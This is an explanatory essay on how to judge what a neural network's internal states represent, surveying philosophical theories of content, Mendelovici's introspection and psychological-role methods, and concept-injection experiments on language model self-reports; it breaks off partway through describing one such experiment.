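# How to check what a neural network represents without assuming a theory of content

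## What it means to say that a network represents something

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic are set by training rather than written by hand, so researchers who want to know how a network does its task have to study its insides. They often describe what they find by saying that part of the network represents something, for example that a certain direction in its activations represents horses.

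The claim that a direction in a network represents horses relates two things that are easy to confuse. The direction, an item inside the network, is what philosophers call the vehicle. What it stands for, horses or the property of being a horse, is its content. A content attribution is a claim that a given vehicle has a given content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work, where the word "feature" is used for both vehicle and content. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote of features "connected by weights", which puts features inside the network. In the same paper, they wrote of neurons that detect the eyes and whiskers of a cat, which are in the picture.

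Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing are separate research questions. A researcher might precisely locate the direction that responds to French text and still not know whether it represents the French language or only a set of words that tend to occur together.

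### Vehicles and the tools for finding them

An activation is the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given input. A layer of 4,000 units produces 4,000 such numbers, which together define a point *h* in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction *d* in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit, and the product *d* · *h* gives a score for how far the point lies along *d*. Calling *d* a horse direction means at least that this score is high for pictures of horses and low for most others. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often don't match anything recognisable. Williams and colleagues explain that many researchers now suspect networks spread each feature across many neurons, in directions almost at right angles to one another.

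A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from the activations. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing as one of the prominent ways to analyse language networks and reviews its shortcomings. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the linear probe, which takes the activations *h* of one layer and computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). The probe learns the numbers in *W* and *b*, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, horse and no horse, the difference between the two rows of *W* is a direction, so a successful probe gives a candidate for *d*.

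An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see its effect. A researcher can remove the part of the activations that lies along *d* (ablation), overwrite activations with those from a run on another input (patching), or add a multiple of *d* (steering). An input attribution is a score for how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to the output. It is usually called "feature attribution", where "feature" means a part of the input.

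A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to rebuild each of the first network's activations from a few of them. The experimenter doesn't specify the directions in advance, and someone has to label them afterwards. The dictionary also depends on the settings the experimenter chooses. Williams and colleagues describe "feature splitting", in which changing the settings yields more and finer directions, or fewer and coarser ones, so a single horse direction might split into several.

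With these tools, a researcher can learn what *d* correlates with, what changes when *d* changes, and which pixels mattered. These facts alone don't make *d* a representation of horses, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

### Causes, and how a state can be wrong

A theory of content explains what gives a state its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Most of the debate has been about the second question.

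The simplest answer appeals to causes. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, use "tracking theories" for views on which representing consists in detecting things in the environment, carrying information about them or otherwise corresponding to them. Fred Dretske developed the informational version most carefully. He holds that a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* obtains and, under certain background conditions, the probability of *C* given *R* is one. Applying this to the horse direction requires only statistics on how often horses are present when the score is high. The standard is so strict that if the score were high for ninety-nine horses and one cow under the same conditions, it would not indicate horses. A looser standard, which requires only that *R* raise the probability of *C*, is too permissive, since a high score probably also carries information about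 grass, saddles and daylight.

Suppose that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, and that the horse direction also scores high on cows photographed on a dark night. On this theory, the direction's content is *horse or cow on a dark night*, so the network made no mistake about the cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same argument using Joan, who takes a small fox for a cat. Once a fox has caused her belief, the theory includes foxes in what the belief is about, so each error becomes a correct representation just by occurring. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Mendelovici and Bourget note that disjunctive contents are not a problem in themselves, because someone might really have a concept of *mouse or rat*. But the theory gives no way to distinguish such a concept from a simple one wrongly applied.

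Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to machine learning, using the example of a dog state that a horse triggers in poor light. They also point out that a dog causes the state through the light it reflects and the image on the retina, which are causes of the state too. In an image classifier, the last link in this chain is an array of pixels, and the network responds to horses only through those pixels. Causes alone therefore give no reason to say that a state represents the animal rather than a later link in the chain.

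Harding (2023) argues in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that before calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property, a researcher should show that the pattern carries information about the property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the pattern can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the last condition because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant for its own purposes. The three papers disagree about whether to list misrepresentation as a separate condition, but a theory that made error impossible would face problems under all three sets of criteria.

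Dretske's early remedy was to let content depend only on what causes a state, or would cause it, during a period of learning. This does not help much, even for networks, where the training set is a finite file that someone can inspect. Cows on dark nights can cause the state during learning too, and the condition "or would cause it" also includes cows that did not appear then but would have caused the state if they had.

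### Other accounts of what fixes content

Teleological theories add the idea of a function. On Dretske's later view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On Ruth Millikan's, it represents, roughly, the condition that must hold for the system using the state to do its own job. Most defenders of these views hold that an item's function is what past selection favoured it for. An item can fail at its function, as a damaged gland can fail to secrete its hormone. These theories therefore allow for error, as when the dark cow triggers a state whose function is to indicate horses. Networks have no ancestors, but several theorists allow functions to arise from learning or conditioning. Landau and Keren think that Nicholas Shea's version, which is based on learning, design and the stabilising of successful behaviour, could extend to networks.

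To apply a historical theory of content, someone would need to know what the horse direction did during training that led training to keep it, and which later parts of the network use it. That history does not always settle what the direction represents. If every horse in the training photographs stood behind a fence, and no other animal did, training rewarded detecting fences as much as detecting horses. Another difficulty comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes. The equivalent here is a network whose randomly generated weights happen to match the trained network's exactly. On a strict historical view, its horse direction represents nothing. Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing at first, but holds that they gain content as it interacts and learns.

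On Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, a state represents horses if horses cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because horses do. If the link from horses to the state were broken, the links from ponies and cows would break too, but breaking the link from cows would leave the link from horses intact. The theory makes no use of history, but applying it to *d* requires knowing what would happen under changes that nobody has made. An engineer could try some of them by retraining or editing the network, though there are many ways to break a link and they might not all give the same answer. Mendelovici and Bourget report that critics have also objected that the theory seems to make the state represent the pattern horses project onto the senses, because the link from horses itself depends on that pattern. For a classifier, this would be a pattern of pixels.

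Functional-role theories say that a state's content depends on its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Work on causal abstraction comes close to applying this idea. A researcher writes a simple causal model of how a task could be done, with named variables, and tests whether interventions on the network's internal states have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, a variable's role in such a model captures a vehicle's content (for example, "the two shapes are the same") well. The vehicles are not generally single neurons, and researchers often find them only after rotating the activation space.

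A functional-role theorist would ask what later layers do with the horse direction's score, such as whether they use it to raise the score for "animal" and lower the one for "vehicle". This view has trouble with near misses. If a circuit *M* almost matches a network, then on the paper's account the network strictly implements some other circuit, *M\**. A direction that nearly plays the role of a horse variable may therefore, strictly, have the role of something nobody has a word for. The view also has trouble with error. If a state's role is simply everything it is disposed to do, then responding to dark cows is part of the role, and the theorist has to explain why that part should not count.

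The phenomenal intentionality theory explains content in terms of conscious experience. On its usual version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) calls moderate, every state that is about something either gets its content directly from conscious experience or derives it at least partly from states that do. A strong version allows only the direct kind, and a weak one claims only that some content arises from experience. To judge the horse direction, a defender of the moderate version would need to know whether the network has experiences and, if it has none, whether its states could derive content from elsewhere.

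The entry describes three ways an unconscious state might get its content from conscious states. It might be a disposition to have a conscious state, or it might stand in suitable functional relations to conscious states. On either account, a network with no experience of its own seems unlikely to represent anything. On the third account, which Uriah Kriegel defends, the conscious states belong to a possible ideal interpreter, so it seems the horse direction could still represent something. The theory and a tracking theory could also both be true, if consciousness itself turned out to be a form of tracking.

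Frances Egan has defended a deflationary view, which treats content as a gloss that theorists add to a computational description to explain how the computation serves some task. One would then need to know what the investigator is trying to explain, and whether the label "horse" helps explain it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* comes somewhat close to this view of belief. According to a passage that Williams and colleagues quote from it, its requirements come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as belief-like. For a deflationist, once the explanation is complete, there is no deep fact about *d* left to discover, though defenders of the other theories think there is.

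### Choosing the theory first

One way to decide what a network represents is to pick the theory of content that seems best and apply it. Cappelen and Dever take this approach in their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from the externalism of Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke, the view that what words and thoughts refer to depends partly on causal and social connections outside the head. They apply this view to AI and conclude that looking inside a network will not reveal the content of its states.

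Their main example is a system that classifies cases as "high risk". They ask why its output means *high risk* rather than whatever combination of inputs produces it. They propose a process they call AI anchoring, in which the labels that people gave the training examples tie the output to a property in the world. This accounts for error, because if the label anchors the output to risk, the system is mistaken whenever it marks a safe case as high risk, even if it does so reliably. They use an imaginary StopSignDetector to make the related point that a correlation between its output and some property *S* is not enough to make *S* the content.

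The anchoring account leaves a good deal open, as Cappelen and Dever acknowledge. They state two candidate rules, K1 and K2, for getting from the training labels to a content, and the rules assign different contents. An investigator could not find out which is right by examining the system, since the theory was supposed to settle that. Cappelen and Dever also recommend starting from the assumption that the system is a high-risk detector. That may be a sensible way to build a theory, but it doesn't test whether the system detects risk. Anchoring also works most naturally for outputs, because people label photographs "horse" but don't label directions in a middle layer. The account would need a further step to assign a content to *d*.

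In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations of behaviour, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, rather than from the theory of content they had already worked out. They say explicitly that their argument does not presuppose functionalism. The book is about the mind of a whole system, so it does not replace their earlier account of what fixes content.

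Harding's criteria are a milder example of the theory-first approach. She draws them from philosophical work on representation and turns them into instructions for choosing probes and interventions, so they are far easier to apply than a theory of anchoring. But conclusions based on them are still only as reliable as that philosophical work.

### The circularity

Most interpretability researchers rely on a premise close to an informational theory of content, though they would say that they have chosen no theory. They run thousands of photographs through the network, find a direction *d* whose score rises when a horse is present, check that it rises for little else, and label it "horse". To conclude from this correlation that *d* represents horses, they must assume that what a state correlates with is a guide to what it represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the connection explicit,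 stating that informational theories are what "make sense of the relevance of probes" to mental representation. A researcher who then offers a probe's success as independent support for an informational account of *d* has already used that account to interpret the result.

One reply is that correlation is evidence of content without being part of it, as a footprint is evidence of a bear. Someone who rejects informational theories could then still treat a probe's success as a clue. This seems right as far as it goes, but people learned to trust footprints by seeing bears make them. To learn how far to trust correlation as a guide to content, one would need cases in which the content was already known some other way, and it is hard to say what that other way has been for the insides of networks.

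The question also matters in practice. Landau and Keren discuss the claim that large models converge on one shared representation of reality as they improve. The evidence for this claim is a measure of whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In a 2026 follow-up, Gröger and colleagues proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows with the size of the model. A large network has so many directions that some will line up with horses by accident. Correcting for this effect removed much of the reported convergence, although some local similarities remained.

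Interpreting an intervention also requires an assumption about content, even though the intervention is causal. If steering along *d* makes the network write about horses, concluding that *d* represents horses assumes that effects are a guide to content, which is close to a functional-role theory.

*From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) explicitly assumes that some vectors represent objects, and deliberately leaves it to others to explain whether causes, inferences, environment or history make this true. This is reasonable for formal semantics, but it does not help a reader who wants to know whether the horse label is correct.

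Such a reader needs a theory-independent method, which is a way to find out what a state represents without relying on any theory of content. Angela Mendelovici has proposed two for human minds, introspection and examining a state's psychological role.

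## Testing claims about content by introspection and psychological role

Mendelovici sets out her method in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), which defends a version of the phenomenal intentionality theory. Someone can accept the method without the theory, because the method can be used to check what any theory of content predicts. It starts from a definition of intentionality, the way some states are about something. Mendelovici defines it ostensively, by pointing to examples, as someone might explain "gold" by pointing to a ring. Stratman's (2021) review of the same title quotes her definition, which says that intentionality is the feature that people in clear cases sometimes notice in themselves by introspection and feel drawn to describe with words such as "about", "of" or "represent".

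Woodward, in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, mentions some other definitions of intentionality, which appeal to truth, to successful behaviour or to what cognitive science posits. Each of these assumes something about what intentionality does, and might pick out some other feature of the mind. Defining intentionality by pointing at examples leaves open what the examples have in common, just as pointing at a gold ring leaves open what gold is made of.

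### Superficial character and deep nature

*Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects* (Mendelovici, 2017) distinguishes the deep nature of an intentional state or its content from its superficial character. The deep nature is what the state or content really is, metaphysically, while the superficial character consists of the surface features that mark it as the state or content it is.

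Anyone who thinks that grass is green can tell that the thought is about grass and the colour green, not snow and the colour white. Philosophers disagree about what that content is. It might be the set of all possible worlds in which grass is green, a structure with grass and greenness as parts, or a property of the thinker's own mental state. They also disagree about whether having the thought consists in a tracking relation, a relation to an abstract object, or a condition of the thinker that isn't a relation. The thinker can know what she is thinking without settling these questions, just as a shopper can tell a lemon from a lime without knowing plant genetics.

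Theories of content are theories of its deep nature, but as Woodward explains, rival theories predict different superficial characters for the same state. We can therefore test these predictions if we can find the state's superficial character without relying on the theories.

Introspection is one way to check what a state represents without assuming a theory of content. In *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) think everyone should accept that someone can tell she is thinking about a white sandy beach rather than the inside of a volcano or the state of the stock market. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) says that introspection can be wrong and may not reach every state, but that in some cases it gives fairly good evidence of what a state represents. She thinks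 it reveals a content's superficial character but not its deep nature, such as whether it is a set of worlds or a structured proposition.

The other way to test a claim about a state's content is to look at the state's psychological role, which is its effects on a person's inferences, speech, actions and thoughts about her own thoughts. Someone who sees a red tomato is likely to believe that there is a red tomato in front of her, to conclude that it isn't green, to say "This is red" and perhaps to reach for it. An observer can infer the content from these effects without knowing what makes the state have it. Mendelovici considers the worry that the easiest way to learn which inferences people make is to ask them, which relies on introspection again. She agrees that this is the most natural way, but expects even a sceptic about introspection to accept that behaviour also gives some evidence.

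Testing claims about content by psychological role resembles a functional-role theory but need not assume one. A role can be evidence of a content without being what fixes it, as a footprint can be evidence of a bear. In people, introspection supplies cases in which someone already knows the content, and an investigator can compare roles with those cases. So introspection probably provides some of the justification for the role method, and it is a further question whether that justification holds for systems that aren't conscious.

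### The colour case

Mendelovici's main test case is the experience of colour. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, her visual system responds to the tomato's surface reflectance, the proportion of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength. On a tracking theory, a state represents what it tracks, so the theory predicts that her experience represents a reflectance.

She then introspects and, according to Mendelovici, finds a simple red quality that seems to belong to the tomato and doesn't seem to be a relation to anything else or a disposition to reflect light. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such qualities edenic colours, meaning colours just as they appear to be. Mendelovici and Bourget argue that the experience's psychological role also supports this content. The experience leads her to believe that the tomato is red, but not to form beliefs about reflectances, to think that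 she is seeing one or to act in ways aimed at one. Mendelovici calls the difference between the content the theory predicts and the content found by both methods a mismatch. She counts it against the theory because a theory of what states represent should at least give the right answer in the clearest cases.

Mendelovici and Bourget credit another version of the argument, based on similarity, to the philosopher Adam Pautz. A certain red looks more like a certain violet than either looks like a certain yellow. But the reflectances that produce the red and the violet are each closer to the one that produces the yellow than to each other. If experiences of colour represented reflectances, the represented colours would resemble one another as the reflectances do. They don't, so the colours and the reflectances must be different properties.

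The problem may extend well beyond colour. Woodward adds other sensory qualities, moral properties and the self as things that people probably represent but don't track, since nothing can track what doesn't exist. He also explains why Mendelovici thinks functional-role theories do no better. In her view, theories that use only roles inside the system leave content indeterminate, and those that add tracking relations to fix this have the same mismatch.

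In another review with the book's title, *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Pautz raises a reply from Alex Byrne and David Hilbert that the red quality may simply be the reflectance, even though introspection doesn't show that it is. Mendelovici answers that the identity is poorly motivated. Pautz thinks this may be too strong. Mendelovici accepts that a tomato's round shape is a real property that people represent by tracking it, so the simplest and most uniform view may treat its colour the same way. Pautz agrees with her that tracking theories fail, but thinks defeating them may take more empirical arguments.

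Byrne and Hilbert's reply to the argument from introspection seems strong because of Mendelovici's own distinction. If introspection doesn't reveal deep nature, it can't rule out that the red quality is at bottom a reflectance. Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, though it doesn't seem to be. The evidence from psychological role has the same weakness, since a thirsty child can want water without having any beliefs about hydrogen. To block the reply, Mendelovici needs to show that introspection reveals red to be simple, and doesn't just fail to reveal its detail.

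The similarity argument is stronger because it relies on judgements people make, which we can compare with measured reflectances, rather than on what introspection leaves out. A tracking theorist could still say that the judgements reflect how the visual system codes reflectances, not how the reflectances themselves compare. But experiments on vision could provide evidence for or against that claim.

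Careful observers also disagree about what they find by introspection. Mendelovici holds that an experience of a white page contains only one whiteness-related quality. Woodward looked at the corner of his office, where two white walls meet a white ceiling under uneven light, and found both a range of whites and greys and a single uniform white. He concludes that whiteness is present in the experience in two ways. This disagreement doesn't discredit introspection for telling beaches from volcanoes, but the colour argument requires more than that.

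### Reliable but wrong

If tomatoes lack the simple red quality, as Mendelovici thinks, then every experience of a red tomato is mistaken. Yet people constantly use colour to find things. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) explains how both could be true by comparing experience with the SAT, the US college admissions test. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what its designers meant it to measure. Some critics claim that SAT scores are stable but are poor predictors of success at college. The scores would then track something other than scholastic aptitude, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income.

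A mental state could be reliable in the same way without being accurate. Mendelovici gives the current definition in three conditions. A representation *R* of a property *P* reliably misrepresents for an organism if and only if:

- *R* represents *P*;
- every time the organism uses *R* to attribute *P* to something, the attribution is false;
- these attributions reliably occur together with some type of condition in the world.

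The earlier version required only that most or all of the attributions be false. A danger signal that mostly gives false alarms might have met that condition, and she tightened it after the philosopher Marc Artiga pointed out that it was too weak.

Even if nothing is coloured, someone who misperceives her car as red every day can still find it in a car park by looking for red. Similarly, even if nothing is sweet or bitter, a person can still avoid poisons by taste, as long as sugary things reliably produce one experience and toxic things another. These tasks require only that the same things keep producing the same states. Hallucinations don't recur this reliably, and illusions are exceptions in systems that mostly get things right.

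Tracking theories have trouble here because each specifies conditions that give a state its content, and a state can't be wrong under those conditions. On one of the three versions Mendelovici considers, a state represents whatever it corresponds to when it helps its owner survive or flourish. The red state corresponds to a reflectance when it helps its owner find the car, so on this version it correctly represents that reflectance.

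On a teleological theory, a state's content depends instead on what the state corresponded to when it helped the owner's ancestors. This leaves some room for error, because the world may have changed. Perhaps the ancestors lived among coloured things, the colours vanished, and the state now corresponds to reflectances. But tracking reflectances is useful, so selection would eventually make reflectances the content, and the descendants' experiences would be correct.

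On Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, the state represents colours only if breaking the causal link between colours and the state would also break the link between reflectances and the state. But if nothing is coloured, colours already don't cause the state, and reflectances still do. Fodor could appeal to a law that connects colours to the state even though no colour ever triggers it. Mendelovici finds this contrived. The state is reliable because of its connection with reflectances, so it is hard to believe that this connection depends on a stronger one with something that doesn't exist.

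She thinks the problem is that all these theories tie accuracy to some other kind of success, such as usefulness or a robust causal connection, so a false state must also have something else wrong with it. She calls reliable misrepresentation clean if the state has the features that reliability tends to bring (it is useful, stable across generations and robustly caused) and its only fault is that it is false. Tracking theories can allow reliable misrepresentation in odd or temporary circumstances, but they can't allow clean cases.

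This matters because clean cases aren't absurd. Mendelovici doesn't argue in the paper that any exist, but she gives two reasons why a theory of content shouldn't exclude them. One is that they could be useful in psychological explanations. People can use felt heaviness to pick out a dictionary in a dark room, but they may also infer from it that the dictionary would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps the experience represents heaviness as an intrinsic property of the book, while tracking a relation between the book and the Earth. The tracking would explain why people recognise the book, and the false content would explain the bad inference. Psychologists should be able to consider this explanation on its merits.

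The other reason is that a theory without clean cases proves too much. Introspection shows that people represent redness, and their experiences of redness are useful, stable and robustly caused. If a tracking theory is true, a property that people represent under those conditions must have instances, so some things are red. This conclusion follows without anyone examining an object, yet whether objects have colours seems to be something one would learn partly by studying them.

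### Artiga's defence of teleosemantics

Artiga (2013), in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, argues that teleosemantics, the family of teleological theories that includes Millikan's, can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, and that nothing is wrong with excluding the rest. According to the theory, a state represents whatever explains why the mechanism that produces it was selected. He thinks the complaint that a state can't fail to represent that feature only restates the theory. Mendelovici replies that an obvious consequence of a theory can still be a bad one, and that she has given reasons for thinking this one is bad.

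Artiga also defends the inference from a property's being represented to its existence. For a teleosemanticist, representing a property under good conditions consists in that property having explained why the system was selected, and whatever explained something must have existed. Mendelovici compares this with an imaginary "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true, so whatever she imagines is true. A defender could replace "she imagines it" with "it is true" and get the harmless claim that whatever is true is true, but this wouldn't make the original claim any more credible.

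The analogy shows that Artiga can't justify the step just by translating it. The step may still be true, and other evidence for teleosemantics would support it if that evidence were strong enough. The philosopher David Bourget suggested to Mendelovici that a tracking theorist might deny that anyone is entitled to accept the theory before establishing that colours exist. This would remove the easy proof, but it would also mean that philosophers have accepted tracking theories on inadequate evidence.

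Artiga also appeals to the principle that any innately represented property must once have had instances, which he thinks philosophers and scientists already accept. Some critics have denied that anyone could have an innate concept of a carburettor, and he takes their reason to be that there were no carburettors when humans evolved. Mendelovici thinks their point was instead that the concept would have been useless to human ancestors, and that natural selection requires a representation to be useful, whether or not it is accurate. She seems to be right, since the passages she quotes from the critics concern survival and reproduction.

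The main disagreement is over the claim that people represent redness. Artiga, like Millikan, denies that introspection gives special access to content. He allows that science might find that colour experiences track nothing, in which case they would represent nothing. Mendelovici answers that the discovery would then be unthinkable, because someone whose colour concepts had no content couldn't have any thoughts about colours, including the thought that there are none.

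She also argues that tracking theorists themselves rely on theory-independent judgements. They worry about the disjunction problem only because they already judge that a person's horse concept doesn't mean *horse or cow on a dark night*. If the theory alone determined what the concept meant, they could accept the disjunction.

Theorists sometimes accept the surprising contents their theories assign. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind animals called kimus, one of which acquires by mutation a state that red light triggers. Red light shines from a hilltop every morning, and kimus with the state like it and climb towards it. This takes them away from their predators, the snorfs, which can't climb hills, so the state spreads through the population. On Millikan's theory, the state represents something to do with snorfs, such as their absence. Pietroski thinks its content, whatever it is, has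 nothing to do with snorfs. Millikan accepts her theory's prediction, and Mendelovici wonders what could count as independent evidence against the theory if this case doesn't. But kimus can't report their thoughts, so the evidence here comes from psychological role alone, and Millikan has more room to resist it than she would with a person's thought about a horse.

### Testing theories against what scientists say

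Those who distrust introspection might look to science for independent evidence. Karen Neander proposed that the contents a theory assigns should fit the best scientific explanation of the capacity in question. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026), a conference paper, sets out three requirements for such a test. Scientists would have to ascribe the same content whenever the same circumstances recurred, their explanations would have to be reliable evidence about content, and their ascriptions would have to be independent of the theory under test, so that changing the theory would not change them.

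Scientists' explicit descriptions aren't consistent enough to meet these conditions. Studies of the A2 cell, a nerve cell in the moth's auditory system, variously mention bat echolocation calls, the risk of predation by bats, and ultrasound. The language is also often ambiguous. A scientist who writes that a cell "responds to" or "signals" something may not mean that it represents that thing.

Philosophers can instead reconstruct the content that an explanation needs, as Neander did for toads. T5-2 neurons in the toad's visual system are sensitive to worm-like stimuli rather than to prey as such, so Neander concluded that the content is *worm-like stimulus* and not *prey*. But *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* argues that the neuroscience supports this conclusion only with a further premise, that a state must be causally sensitive to what it represents. The premise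 comes from Neander's own theory of content, so the test is partly circular. Mendelovici and Bourget make much the same criticism. They regard the premise as a vague statement of a causal theory, which proponents of functional-role or phenomenal theories would be unlikely to accept.

In the colour case, Neander accepts that perceptual experiences of colour represent reflectances, which she calls "kolors", so she doesn't see the mismatch as a mistake. Mendelovici and Bourget grant that her principles may suit the notion of representation used in cognitive science. They doubt that this notion is the same as everyday intentionality, and suggest studying each without importing assumptions from the other. Anyone who calls a direction in a network a representation of horses should therefore say which of the two they mean.

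### What a theory of content has to get right

Stratman worries that Mendelovici's ostensive definition favours her own theory. His example is the belief that he needs to pick up his daughter from school at 3 pm, which guides what he does all day although he is aware of it only now and then. On Mendelovici's theory, the belief is genuinely intentional only while he is aware of it, and at other times it represents only in a derived sense. He suggests that if this result follows from how she defined "intentionality", the dispute may be merely verbal.

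Part of Stratman's worry can be answered. Pointing to introspected examples doesn't exclude beliefs outside awareness, just as pointing to a gold ring doesn't exclude gold that nobody has dug up. Mendelovici needs separate arguments that such beliefs differ in kind from the examples. She also maintains that other ways of picking out the phenomenon are at least meant to include the one she points to. But the worry has some force as a point about evidence. If the examples come from introspection, introspection is the natural way to settle disputes about them. Someone who started from cognitive science would have less reason to defer to introspection.

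In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), Stich asked what would make a theory of content correct and found more than one answer. A theory might aim to describe the everyday concept people use when they say what someone believes or wants, in which case it would be correct if it captured the tacit knowledge behind those judgements. Stich doubted that the usual philosophical method of proposing a definition and looking for counterexamples could capture this knowledge, because psychologists hadn't found any everyday concept that fits a strict definition. For instance, people may decide whether an animal is a bird by comparing it with a typical bird rather than by applying necessary and sufficient conditions.

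Alternatively, a theory might aim to say what representation really is, regardless of what people ordinarily think it is. Stich compares this to studying disease. An anthropologist can describe how a culture conceives of disease, but someone who wants to know what disease is should study medicine. Such a theory of content would have to describe, and perhaps improve, the notion that the best cognitive science uses. Different branches of cognitive science may use different notions, so Stich thinks there may be several correct theories that don't compete.

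Mendelovici draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar point. She argues that if tracking theories had no common target, each would just describe its own favourite relation, and all of them could be true together. But their defenders clearly think they disagree, so they must have some way to identify a shared target that doesn't come from their theories. Stich could reply that the defenders are wrong about how much they disagree. He seems to be right at least about the notions used in cognitive science, because the studies of moths and toads don't obviously concern one common thing. It is much harder to believe that different accounts of a person's thought about a beach have no shared subject.

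### A standard in three parts

Mendelovici doesn't state a general standard for theory-independent methods, but her arguments and the conditions in the 2026 conference paper suggest one. On this reconstruction, a method gives a theory-independent check on content if:

1. its users don't derive its verdict from a theory of content;
2. its verdict could contradict any of the theories, including the one its users prefer;
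3. there is separate reason to trust the method.

Neander's reading of the toad studies fails the first condition because it needs a premise from her own theory. The second condition guards against methods that happen to suit only one theory, even though nobody derived them from it. Mendelovici's methods meet it reasonably well. The belief about the 3 pm pickup influences behaviour all day, so its psychological role suggests that it has its content all day. At first sight, this counts against her theory, just as the colour case counts against tracking theories. She replies that the belief represents only in a derived sense. A tracking theorist might reasonably ask to be allowed a similar reply about colour.

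A coin toss would meet the first two conditions. If heads meant *horse* and tails meant *fence*, the verdict would not come from a theory of content and could contradict any such theory. The third condition, a separate reason to trust the method, excludes methods like this. For introspection and psychological role, the best such reason is probably that they tend to agree in ordinary cases, although each could go wrong without the other. For example, someone who reports that she is thinking about a beach might then look up trains to the coast. If she looked up share prices instead, an observer would have some reason to doubt her report.

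## What language models report about their own internal states

Introspection can only be used to check a network that can report on its own states. Language models, which are trained to continue text, can answer questions about themselves, unlike image classifiers. If those answers were reliable, a researcher could find out what a direction in a model's activations represents by activating that direction and asking the model.

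Researchers can't take a language model's reports about its internal states at face value. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model could produce a convincing report of an inner state by imitation, regardless of what was happening in its layers. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it.

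### Introspection in people and in other systems

Philosophers usually understand introspection as giving people judgements only about their own minds, and only about what is happening in them now or was happening a moment ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds that many philosophers require it to be fairly direct, which excludes learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror.

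The entry describes much evidence that people are poor judges of why they do things. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that the position of a pair of stockings strongly influenced whether shoppers preferred it, but the shoppers denied this when asked. Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as the chosen one. The participants noticed only 28% of the switches. Some explained choices they hadn't made, including a man who had picked a dark-haired woman but, when shown the photograph of a blonde, said he loved blondes.

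These people were wrong about the causes of their choices. People's reports of what they are thinking seem more reliable. In one study, participants judged whether pairs of letters such as MO and RP were in alphabetical order. When they said afterwards that they had run through the letters in between, their reaction times rose with the number of letters they reported. When they said that the answer had come automatically, they had answered quickly however far apart the letters were. The reaction times provide an independent check on the reports. Mendelovici's examples, such as telling a thought about a beach from one about a volcano, are closer to this case than to the stockings. Peter Carruthers is more pessimistic, arguing that a shopper who says she chose a pair because it was softest may not even have judged it softest.

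Introspection in a machine might be quite different from human introspection. *What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) defines introspection as a process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour at the time. This deliberately broad definition covers people who work out their own states by the rules they apply to everyone else, and it doesn't require a system to represent its states as mental. An introspective device could be direct, like a mercury thermometer, or indirect, like a weather app whose reading has passed through many steps. Its output could be like a belief or more like a sensation.

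On this account, a system that introspects might detect only that something in it has changed, as a person can feel unwell without knowing what is wrong. Such introspection would not help us find out what a state represents.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Most recent work on the question builds on an experiment from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added known patterns to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected them.

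He first computed a vector for each concept. For bread, he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations *a* at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations *m* for the same request about other words, which gave the vector *v* = *a* − *m*. To inject it, he replaced the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.

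Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey began adding the vector just before the line that introduced the trial and kept adding it throughout the reply. A second language model graded the answers.

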